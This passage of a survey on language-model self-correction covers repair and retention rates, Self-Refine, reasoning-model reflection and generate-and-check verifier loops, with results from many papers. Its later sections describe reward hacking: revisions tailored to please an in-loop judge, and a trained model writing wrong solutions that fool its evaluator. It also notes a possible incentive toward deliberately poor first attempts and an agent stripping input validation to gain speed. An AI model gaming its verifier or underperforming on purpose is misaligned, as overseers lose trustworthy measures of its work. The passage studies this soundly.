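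The first pass keeps 96 of the 100 right answers and corrects 20 of the 100 wrong ones. An observer would measure k = 0.96 and r = 0.20 and expect accuracy to rise to 83%.

| Passes | Easy answers right | Hard answers right | Actual accuracy | Forecast from the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80 | 36 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 90 | 32 | 61% | 64% |
| 3 | 95 | 29 | 62% | 69% |
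| 5 | 99 | 24 | 61% | 75% |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 57% | 81% |
| Long run | 100 | 0 | 50% | 83% |

The forecast fails because the loop quickly repairs wrong answers to easy questions, and most of the remaining wrong answers are ones it can't repair. The overall repair rate drops from 20% on the first pass to 12% on the second and 6% on the third, while the loop keeps changing right answers to hard questions into wrong ones. Accuracy therefore rises, peaks and falls back to where it began. Constant rates cannot produce this path when k is larger than r.

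Real loops show the same sorting. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tracked GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they repaired faulty programs over up to ten attempts. A failing program was 36 times as likely to recover if another first draft for the same task had passed. More than half of the total improvement came on the first repair attempt. For about 38% of the programs that never recovered, the model returned the same wrong program ten times in a row, so their repair rate was effectively zero. Showing the models their full history raised that share to about 49% and did not improve recovery.

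The repair rate also depends on the kind of error. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), models repaired about 77% of name errors, in which a program uses a name it has not defined, but only about 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs and fails a test. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, and three rounds of revision corrected 68% of all its errors. For a stronger DeepSeek model, calculation slips made up only 22% of the errors, and revision corrected 20% of all errors in the first round and no more after that. A better model may therefore have a lower repair rate, because its remaining errors are harder to correct.

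A curve that flattens early is weaker evidence against constant rates. A mixture of easy and hard problems would produce one, but so would constant rates with a small k − r, since accuracy would then reach U almost at once. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 Codex, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 made most of their successful code repairs in the first two of five passes. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), most accuracy curves were nearly flat after the first of five passes. A rise followed by a fall is stronger evidence against constant rates. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports one in Qwen3-8B, whose average score over six benchmarks peaked after two correction rounds and dipped slightly after the third. However, the dip was small, and the smaller Qwen3-4B kept improving.

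Reitich measured how inaccurate predictions from a single pair of rates can be. In the experiment, one model solved arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, reading another model's solution to each problem first. When new problems had the same mix of levels, rates averaged over all levels predicted accuracy to within 0.8 points. When the new problems all came from one level, the average error grew to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

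The same study tested whether multiplying the rates of two successive steps predicts their combined result. In the second step, Qwen 2.5 checked the answers from the first and could replace them. For the most complex arithmetic, the prediction from pooled rates was almost 11 points too high, and using separate rates reduced the error to about six points. Whether an answer was right or wrong after the first step was a fair but incomplete guide to what the second step would do.

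### Noticing an error and correcting it

A loop repairs a wrong answer only if it detects the error and then produces a right replacement. The repair rate is therefore r = d × c, where d is the chance of detecting an error and c is the chance that the replacement is right after detection. Similarly, the loop spoils a right answer only if it flags the answer as wrong and then replaces it with a wrong one. Either factor can make the repair rate low, and raising d helps little if c is close to zero.

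Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, measured both factors. Their program checked models' statements about chemicals against databases, and when a statement failed, it gave the model the reference value and asked for a new answer. The four models in the main experiment included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The program flagged 19% to 94% of errors (d), depending on the kind of statement, and the models corrected 80–97% of the flagged errors (c). For molecular formulas, 22% of the original answers were wrong, d was 0.82 and c was 0.97. The product rule predicts that 4.5% would still be wrong afterwards, and the measured figure was 4%.

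Detection looks like the bottleneck here only because the program supplied the right value. For formation energies, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, the program caught 19% of errors. Adding a detector that flagged a value when repeated answers disagreed raised that share to about 94%. But the detector could not supply a reference value, 46% of the new answers were right, and the error rate did not improve. The detector also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values.

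*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four-choice mathematics questions and told them only whether their answer was right or wrong. A model that ruled out its wrong first answer and guessed among the other three would be right 33% of the time. Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral-Large found the right answer only 17% of the time after being told they were wrong, compared with 33% for GPT-4o, 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 41% for DeepSeek-R1. Even with perfect error detection, two of the five models did worse than guessing among the remaining choices.

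Even without the outside signal, the models could detect some of their errors. When they reviewed their answers, they changed wrong ones 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, though a model reviewing its own work often repeats the reasoning that produced the mistake. The signal most consistently helped models keep correct answers, which they did at least 97% of the time when told they were right.

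### When most changes are wrong

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, argue that correction is the weak point across models and methods. They examined 14 combinations of model, test and method, using five-round debates among three agents and single rounds of self-correction. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 nano, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.2-1B. In every combination, most changed answers were wrong, from 53% to 94% of them. How often agents changed an answer varied much more. In debates on the harder MATH-500 problems, GPT-4.1 changed its answer at 9.2% of opportunities and Gemini at 1.3%.

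The study counts every changed answer as a detected error, including changes caused by chance or formatting. A larger problem is its conclusion that extra rounds cannot raise expected accuracy while most changes produce wrong answers. A round raises accuracy if it corrects more answers than it spoils. This can happen even when most changes produce wrong answers, because many of those answers may have been wrong already, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect accuracy.

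GPT-4.1's debates on AIME, a set of 60 competition problems, show the difference. The agents changed 431 answers, and 84% of the new answers were wrong, leaving about 68 right. Accuracy still rose from 36.7% to 45.2%, because nearly two-thirds of the first answers were wrong and the agents had more wrong answers to repair than right answers to spoil. At that starting accuracy, they break even when the repair rate is about 0.6 times the spoiling rate. The first exchange of answers produced 6.7 of the 8.5 points gained.

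Nilayam and colleagues also state that fewer than 2% of changes replaced a correct answer. This does not fit their results for Llama-3.2-1B, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 42% to 33% during debate. Its agents changed 426 answers, and about 27 of the new answers were correct. If 2% of the changes had replaced correct answers, only eight or nine would have been lost, and accuracy would have risen slightly. The reported frequency of changes implies about 900 answers per round, so a nine-point fall is a net loss of about 80 correct answers. To lose that many despite gaining 27, the agents would have had to replace more than 100 correct answers with wrong ones, which is about a quarter of all changes.

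The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Unreadable answers could account for some of it, because the researchers left them out of the count of changes but may have scored them as wrong. The self-correction run with the same model has the same problem, since accuracy fell by ten points even though about 18 of the 159 changed answers were right. The published counts cannot resolve the discrepancy, because they combine right answers that became wrong with wrong answers that stayed wrong.

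## How agents revise their own work

In self-refinement, the retention and repair rates depend on how well a model reviews its own output. Early experiments, in 2023, reported large gains in writing and coding and almost none in mathematics. Later work traced some of the gains to how researchers had set up the comparison. It also found that models often approve their own mistakes and, under some instructions, abandon correct answers.

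### The Self-Refine loop

Self-Refine has one model draft, criticise and revise its work until the feedback signals a stop or the loop reaches its limit. Each of the three prompts contains a few worked examples. In the notation of Madaan and colleagues, where M is the model, x the task and yₜ the latest draft, one pass consists of

feedback: fₜ = M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ)

revision: yₜ₊₁ = M(revision prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

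In one example, the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to N, and the draft adds them one at a time. The feedback points out that this is slow and suggests the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the revision uses.

The researchers tested the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table shows the results for GPT-4.

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4% | 74.6% |
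| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Inventing an acronym | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Making code more readable | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Making code faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Writing a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Solving school mathematics problems | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The figures for conversation, sentiment and acronyms show how often judges preferred each version in head-to-head comparisons, not how good either version was. Humans judged a subset of the outputs, and GPT-4 stood in for them elsewhere. Its preferences correlated with theirs at 68% to 82%, depending on the task. A model may favour text revised in response to its own criticisms, so the human comparisons are stronger evidence. In one of these, people preferred ChatGPT's refined output to all four of its independent drafts, which suggests that the gain did not come only from more attempts.

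Specific feedback mattered more for some tasks than for others. At reversing the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with a general request to improve the text, and zero with no feedback. At speeding up code, the corresponding scores were 27.5%, 26.0% and 24.8%.

The gain in writing with given concepts had a simpler cause. Huang and colleagues noticed that the draft prompt did not clearly ask for all the concepts, while the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. When they reran the experiment with GPT-3.5, Self-Refine raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. Adding one sentence to the draft prompt that asked for all the concepts raised the first draft's coverage to 81.8%. Running Self-Refine on these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1% and took seven times as many model calls.

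### Stopping at the right answer

Other early papers, including *Reflexion*, reported that revision also improved reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that in these experiments the harness had compared each answer with the known correct one and ended the loop as soon as they matched. The model therefore revised only wrong answers and had no chance to turn a right answer into a wrong one. This check is impossible outside a test, where nobody has the correct answers.

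Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with and without this stopping rule. The tests covered school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA).

| Model and test | First answer | Stopping at the correct answer | Without the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
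| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The stopping rule alone accounts for much of the improvement. CommonsenseQA offers five options per question, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would fix half of them in two rounds. Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, it would reach about 88%, close to the model's 89.7%.

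Some of the losses without the rule are small. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions on each of the first two tests and 100 on HotpotQA, so its two-point drop on CommonsenseQA amounts to four questions. But accuracy also fell for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, with Llama 2 dropping from 62% to 36.5% on arithmetic.

*Reflexion* is better evidence for outside feedback than for self-criticism. Its best-known result, 91% on the programming test HumanEval, came from a loop that ran the code against tests as well as reflecting on it verbally, although the model wrote those tests itself. Tayal and colleagues credit the result to verbal self-reflection alone.

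### Approving its own mistakes

In the mathematics experiments of Madaan and colleagues, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, but about 25% of its first answers were wrong. So even if all its objections were justified, ChatGPT approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain from revision rose from almost nothing to more than five points.

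Feedback that did find fault was often wrong too. Madaan and colleagues read 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics. The feedback suggested an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. The model misapplied good feedback in only 6%.

Models also often accept their own first answers to medical questions. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) let models reflect on each answer up to ten times, or until they reported being satisfied. GPT-4o accepted its first answer in over 85% of cases on every dataset, while the smaller GPT-4o mini reflected more often.

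A model that approves most of its own work may favour that work, or it may lack the knowledge to see the errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by giving models the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the claim is placed at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the knowledge to see it but fails to apply that knowledge to its own reply.

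Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when errors are attributed to itself rather than to the user. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors attributed to the user and 20% of those attributed to itself has a blind spot of 75%. Fourteen open models without separate reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5% over about 2,000 errors, which ranged from mistakes in trivial sums to flawed solutions of mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

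The blind spot explains a smaller share of the errors that models make naturally. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Self-Refine may also avoid part of the problem, because its feedback prompt presents the draft as material to review.

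Training data is a likely cause of the blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in datasets used to teach models to follow instructions. In most of these datasets, the typical example contained none, while examples generated by reasoning models often contained dozens. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples generated by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error worked even better and required no training. It reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, and DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, about the same as its reasoning version, R1. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the experiment cannot show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

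### Instructions that presuppose a mistake

An instruction can push a model towards the opposite failure, changing a correct answer. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the prompt asked the model to review its work and "find problems with your answer". One question asked how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if Terry eats two a day and they are priced at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. After the review prompt, it wrote that it had made a mistake and changed the answer.

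Models reviewing their own work can more easily replace a correct answer with a wrong one on multiple-choice questions, because the wrong options often look plausible. On CommonsenseQA, a single review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. More neutral instructions sometimes reduced the loss. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its arithmetic score fell by only half a point, to 91%, but it fell to 88% when they asked it to report any serious problems. Llama 2's score fell sharply with all three wordings they tested.

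Zhang isolated the effect by giving 11 newer open models the same first answers to yes/no questions and varying only the instruction to revise. Average accuracy fell under all five instructions, but least under the neutral one. Harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones by a wider margin when the instruction pushed models more forcefully to switch answers.

A harness can avoid some of this damage by revising only selected answers. Zhang trained a small classifier, or gate, to predict from the first response whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B, revising every yes/no answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only those the gate selected raised it to 86.0%. On a causal reasoning test, however, the gate blocked every useful change for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Its accuracy stayed at 56%, while revising every answer would have raised it to 84%. These gate results are exploratory because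 Zhang could not confirm that every gate was tested on questions kept out of its training data.

Disagreement among several first answers is another possible signal that reflection may help. On HotpotQA questions of medium difficulty, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that reflection helped when most or all of a model's candidate answers were wrong and often hurt when at least half were right. A harness has no way to check which answers are right, so it could use agreement among them as a substitute.

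### Training a model to revise

Prompting does not change a model's learned tendencies. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini models to improve on their first attempts without outside feedback. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of MATH benchmark problems on its first attempt and only 41.4% on its second.

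Training a model to imitate successful revisions made its self-correction worse, because it learned to change answers without learning when to leave them alone. Its accuracy fell from 55.4% on the first attempt to 41.2% on the second. When the training data also included examples in which both attempts were right, accuracy no longer fell, but it rose by only 0.4 points. A variant trained on wrong answers paired with right ones gained 1.8 points, but with the extra examples, its revisions never changed whether an answer was correct.

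Two problems caused these failures. The training examples contained the old model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones. The model could also meet the training objective by improving its first attempt and then repeating it, without learning to revise it. Ordinary reinforcement learning solved only the first problem, because the model trained on its own answers.

The researchers' method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards a correct second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model therefore has to learn to revise. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second attempt's reward:

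bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. If α is 2, the bonus is 2 for correcting a wrong answer, −2 for spoiling a right one, and 0 if the result is unchanged. First-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%, although such a bonus could encourage a deliberately poor first attempt.

Accuracy on the second attempt was 64.4%. Most of the improvement came from leaving right answers unchanged. The share of problems on which revision turned a right answer wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On HumanEval, a trained Gemini 1.0 Pro improved from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts.

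The benefit over simpler training was smaller than these comparisons suggest. A model trained only to get the first attempt right scored 61.8% on MATH with one response, 2.6 points below SCoRe's score with two. But revision combined well with voting. With 32 responses per problem, a vote among independent answers added 7.4 points, while using half the responses for revisions before the vote added 10.5. The researchers trained only a single revision, so the results don't show what a third or fourth attempt would do.

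### Reflection within one answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer partway through their reasoning, write something like "wait", and then check it or try another method. This revision loop runs within a single response, without a separate feedback prompt. Tsui found that such models have little or no blind spot for their own errors, and in some cases corrected them more often than the user's errors.

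In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what happens after a reasoning model first reaches an answer. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked each point where the reasoning reached a candidate answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. The researchers treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection.

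More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. Of all reflections, including those on answers that were already right, mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection after the first candidate answer used between 17% and 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking should matter most.

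Reasoning models may still correct themselves often, since Kang and colleagues counted only from the first complete answer onward and left out any mistakes the model caught before then. Reflection also helped indirectly in training. Models trained on examples with six candidate answers scored about four points higher than models trained on examples with one, and almost all of that gain came from better first answers.

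Kumar and colleagues needed special rewards to keep a model from repeating its first attempt. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) takes a similar approach within a model's reasoning. It trains models on their own successful critiques and then rewards useful reflection. This improved both accuracy and self-correction, but models with 1.5 billion parameters improved little, and the method requires problems with known answers.

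*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for later solutions. It tested five open reasoning models on competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), excluding cases in which the first solution and all later ones were right. In the remaining cases, later solutions changed a right answer to a wrong one 13% to 21% of the time and a wrong answer to a right one only 1% to 7% of the time. They therefore corrected about 1% to 8% of the answers that were wrong at first.

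Late repairs were rare in both studies, but Kang and colleagues found a small net gain from continuing, while Jiang and colleagues found a net loss. Both teams tested Qwen3-8B, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference. They used different benchmarks and divided responses into attempts differently. Jiang's percentages also make harm look more common than it is, because they exclude all the correct answers that stayed correct.

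Jiang and colleagues also inserted a correct warning into Qwen3-8B's reasoning that an early step was wrong. The model corrected the error 67% of the time when it was still on its first solution, but only about 5% of the time in later solutions. In 64% of these later cases, it changed the wording but continued with the same faulty logic, and in the rest it kept the error.

### Tasks that reward a second look

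Revision works better when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* with SAT problems, logic puzzles in which the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a whole formula comes out true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values.

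All five models improved on these puzzles when they reviewed their answers once, without outside feedback. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 76% to 94%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 79% to 93%, and Mistral Large from 35% to 65%. The review changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of puzzles. A short program could make the same check without errors, so the result matters most for tasks with clear requirements that nobody has turned into code.

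Gains were smaller and less reliable on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 11% to 13.5%, but it lost more than three-quarters of its original right answers and gained slightly more new ones than it lost. This looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the average gain was larger on tasks whose answers were easier to verify.

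Revision gave mixed results in word games. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words. Four of the five models scored higher after reconsidering their clues, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower after replacing about 99% of its clues, including good ones. The study did not compare revision with a vote among independent attempts, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

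Newer tests of Self-Refine also show gains, though modest ones. *Streamlined Reflective Evolution for Task-Adaptive Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) tested up to three cycles on five benchmarks. The average score rose from 42.6% to 46.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 43.4% to 44.6% for GPT-4.1 mini. Qwen gained nine points on IFBench, which tests whether a text follows explicit instructions, but lost almost two on HotpotQA.

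Revision helped more when each stage had something specific to check. Zhou and Cheng's system analyzes a model's mistakes on a few training questions, writes instructions for one or more stages of revision, and keeps the versions that score well on other questions. The resulting loops averaged 51.2% with Qwen and 49.0% with GPT-4.1 mini. The Qwen loop used two model calls per question, compared with up to seven for Self-Refine. The finished loop runs without outside feedback, but the method depends on it because the correct answers to the training questions guided the design.

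### Many edits in a row

In open-ended work, early revisions usually bring the largest gains. Madaan and colleagues tracked average scores over three passes.

| Task | Draft | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing sentiment | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Using given concepts | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

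Three-quarters of the gain in code speed came from the first revision. Debugging also becomes less effective over repeated attempts, as the ten-attempt repair experiments in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* showed. Averages can hide large differences between runs. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) tracked the chance of solving individual AIME 2025 problems over successive reflections and found that it jumped in some runs but stayed flat or fell in others.

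When a model revises code without running it, even the first revision can make the code worse. Kumar and colleagues applied Self-Refine to Gemini 1.0 Pro, without further training, on HumanEval, and the model repaired 9.8% of the programs but broke 11.0%.

A program can also get worse in ways that its score does not measure. For example, an agent might make a web form faster by removing the code that checks user input. The form still passes tests with ordinary input, but an attacker may now be able to exploit it. Every later revision starts from this weakened version, and feedback about speed gives the agent no reason to restore the check. A loop that has to preserve security therefore needs to test for it on every pass, even when the requested change is unrelated to security.

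Text can drift in the same way. Madaan and colleagues guarded against this in the acronym task by having the model score several qualities of each version and using the scores to choose the output, instead of always taking the last version. Zhou and Cheng found that repeated edits filled a prompt with redundant instructions. Their system can split an overloaded prompt into two shorter ones, and at the end it discards any final edits that did not raise the score on a separate set of questions.

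## Verification loops that generate, check and retry

In a generate-and-check loop, a verifier checks each draft for errors, and the generator tries again whenever the verifier rejects one. The quality of the accepted work depends on how often drafts are right, how often the verifier accepts wrong ones (false acceptance) and how often it rejects right ones (false rejection).

### What an acceptance is worth

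Let p be the chance that a draft is right, a the false acceptance rate and b the false rejection rate. A draft is both right and accepted with probability p(1 − b), and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)a. The share of accepted work that is correct is therefore

p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

Suppose 30% of drafts are correct, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong drafts (a) and rejects 20% of correct ones (b). Out of 100 drafts, it accepts 24 of the 30 correct ones and 7 of the 70 wrong ones, so 24 of the 31 accepted drafts, or 77%, are correct. The loop generates about three drafts for each one it accepts.

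An accepted draft is right 77% of the time whether it was the first or the twentieth, because each new draft has the same odds. Retries only make it more likely that the loop will accept a draft.

Checking each draft several times can raise the share of accepted drafts that are correct. If the verifier's mistakes are independent from one check to the next, a wrong draft passes five checks once in 100,000 times, and a right one 33% of the time. More than 99.9% of accepted drafts are then correct, but the loop needs about ten drafts per acceptance instead of three.

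Independence is a strong assumption, because some wrong drafts may fool the verifier every time. The last column of the table assumes that 2% of wrong drafts always pass. The verifier accepts the other wrong drafts about 8% of the time, which keeps its overall false acceptance rate on a single check at 10%.

| Passes required | Correct share of accepted work, independent mistakes | Drafts per acceptance, independent mistakes | Correct share if 2% of wrong drafts always pass |
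|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 3.2 | 77% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 6.5 | 91% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 10.2 | 87.5% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 31 | 70% |

With a blind spot of only 2%, the share of accepted drafts that are right peaks at about 91%, then falls as the loop requires more approvals from the same verifier. Each extra pass rejects a fifth of the remaining right drafts but none of the wrong ones that always get through.

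Approval is also less reliable on harder tasks. If only 3% of drafts are right, a draft that the same verifier approves once is correct 20% of the time. If the generator cannot solve the task at all, every draft the verifier accepts is wrong, and the verifier has a 90% chance of accepting at least one of 22 drafts.

### Errors the verifier cannot see

A set of tests used as a verifier checks only the inputs it contains, so rerunning it can't expose errors that appear only on other inputs. The three tests for the median function use only single-digit numbers. A version that sorts the numbers as text would pass all three, but for the list [2, 10, 9] it would place 10 before 2 and return 2 instead of 9.

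In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect of such gaps. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, used the benchmark's original tests as the verifier, and then ran the accepted programs against a much larger hidden set of tests. One task asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. One accepted program converted decimals to whole numbers, an error the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

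Weaker models wrote more of these false solutions, which limits how much they gain from retrying. If a strong model's first answer is right more often than a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model cannot match it, however many attempts it gets. Several of the models tested could not match GPT-4o for this reason.

The researchers also asked how many attempts a loop should allow if a wrong acceptance does more harm than a right one does good. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, even if computing was free. When the harm was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. Most tasks were either easy or hard, and the models solved the easy ones within a few attempts. Later attempts therefore went mostly to hard tasks, where an acceptance is more likely to be wrong.

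The rate of false solutions rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. A subset of tasks with poor tests accounted for much of the effect. These models are all old now, and newer ones may write fewer false solutions, but retrying still cannot remove the ones that pass the tests.

Other experiments with older models differ on how soon the limit matters. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, found that Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving as it generated more answers and checked them itself. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* found that, for two models with 7 billion parameters, search guided by a verifier beat plain repeated sampling when there were few samples but did worse when there were many. Both results fit the arithmetic, because a loop whose accuracy is far below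 its verifier's limit can gain from more attempts, while a loop with a poor verifier soon reaches its limit.

### Revising to please the verifier

A revision is more likely than the first draft to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, because it follows the verifier's comments and moves the draft towards whatever the verifier rewards. A fresh retry, written without those comments, is no more likely to do so than the first draft. If the verifier's standard of quality is wrong, the loop will still revise drafts to meet it. This is called reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it should measure does not.

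Pan, He and colleagues showed this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), using 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, another copy rewrote it, and the loop ran five times. Three human graders per essay, all with a background in the humanities, scored every version against the same written criteria without seeing the earlier versions.

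With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge scored the revised essays much higher than the humans did, although the two had roughly agreed on the originals. Human scores fell in the last round, while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, human scores either stopped improving after the first revision or fell in the last few.

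The judge's weakness came partly from its position in the loop. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay without the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the in-loop judge's scores and the human scores was also no longer statistically significant when the judge and the writer saw different numbers of past drafts. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores for its later essays rose. The experiment is small and the models are old, but the remedy is easy to apply, since a harness can hide the revision history from the verifier.

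Training a generator against a flawed verifier is riskier, because the generator has many thousands of attempts to find the flaw. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from the yes-or-no verdicts of a model evaluator. Its accuracy rose and later collapsed while its reward kept climbing, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes". Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

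### Proofs that must pass five times

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a hard test for verification loops. Its six problems, worth seven points each, require complete written proofs, so a program cannot check a solution by comparing its final answer with the correct one. Unless the proof is in a formal language, the verifier has to be a person or a language model.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built such a loop from prompts alone. It has six steps:

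1. The model writes a solution under instructions that put rigour above reaching an answer.
2. The model reviews and improves the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually spent its entire limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first step, so this gives it a second budget.
3. The same model, prompted as a verifier, checks every step and lists the problems. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may hold but the proof doesn't establish it.
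4. An optional review removes mistaken complaints from the list.
5. The model revises the solution, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times and rejects one that keeps showing serious problems.

The loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 competition with each of three models. When each model instead wrote 32 solutions and chose its own best, human graders gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% of the points, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang ran their loop repeatedly on each problem, so the comparison does not control for the amount of computation.

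Outside evaluations of the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro gave mixed results. On a 2025 contest for university students, the loop scored 94.5% and the model alone 57.7%. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports expert grades for the loop on 60 other proof problems. The loop raised the score from 55.2% to 69.5% on the easier half but only from 17.6% to 24.8% on the harder half. On the 18 hard problems newly written by the researchers, the gain was less than two points. Checking and revising apparently helped little on problems where the model seldom had a workable idea.

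Huang and Yang observed, without measuring error rates, that their verifier seldom missed a critical error, that another run would probably catch one it had missed, and that it often flagged gaps a mathematician would consider minor. This describes a low false acceptance rate and a high false rejection rate, which suits a rule of five passes. The rule protects only against errors that the verifier catches at least some of the time.

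The wording of the verifier's prompt can matter as much as the number of passes. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-30B-A3B to judge 204 competition proofs that humans had graded. With a general prompt, the model accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt taken from an olympiad agent, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of those it accepted were correct.

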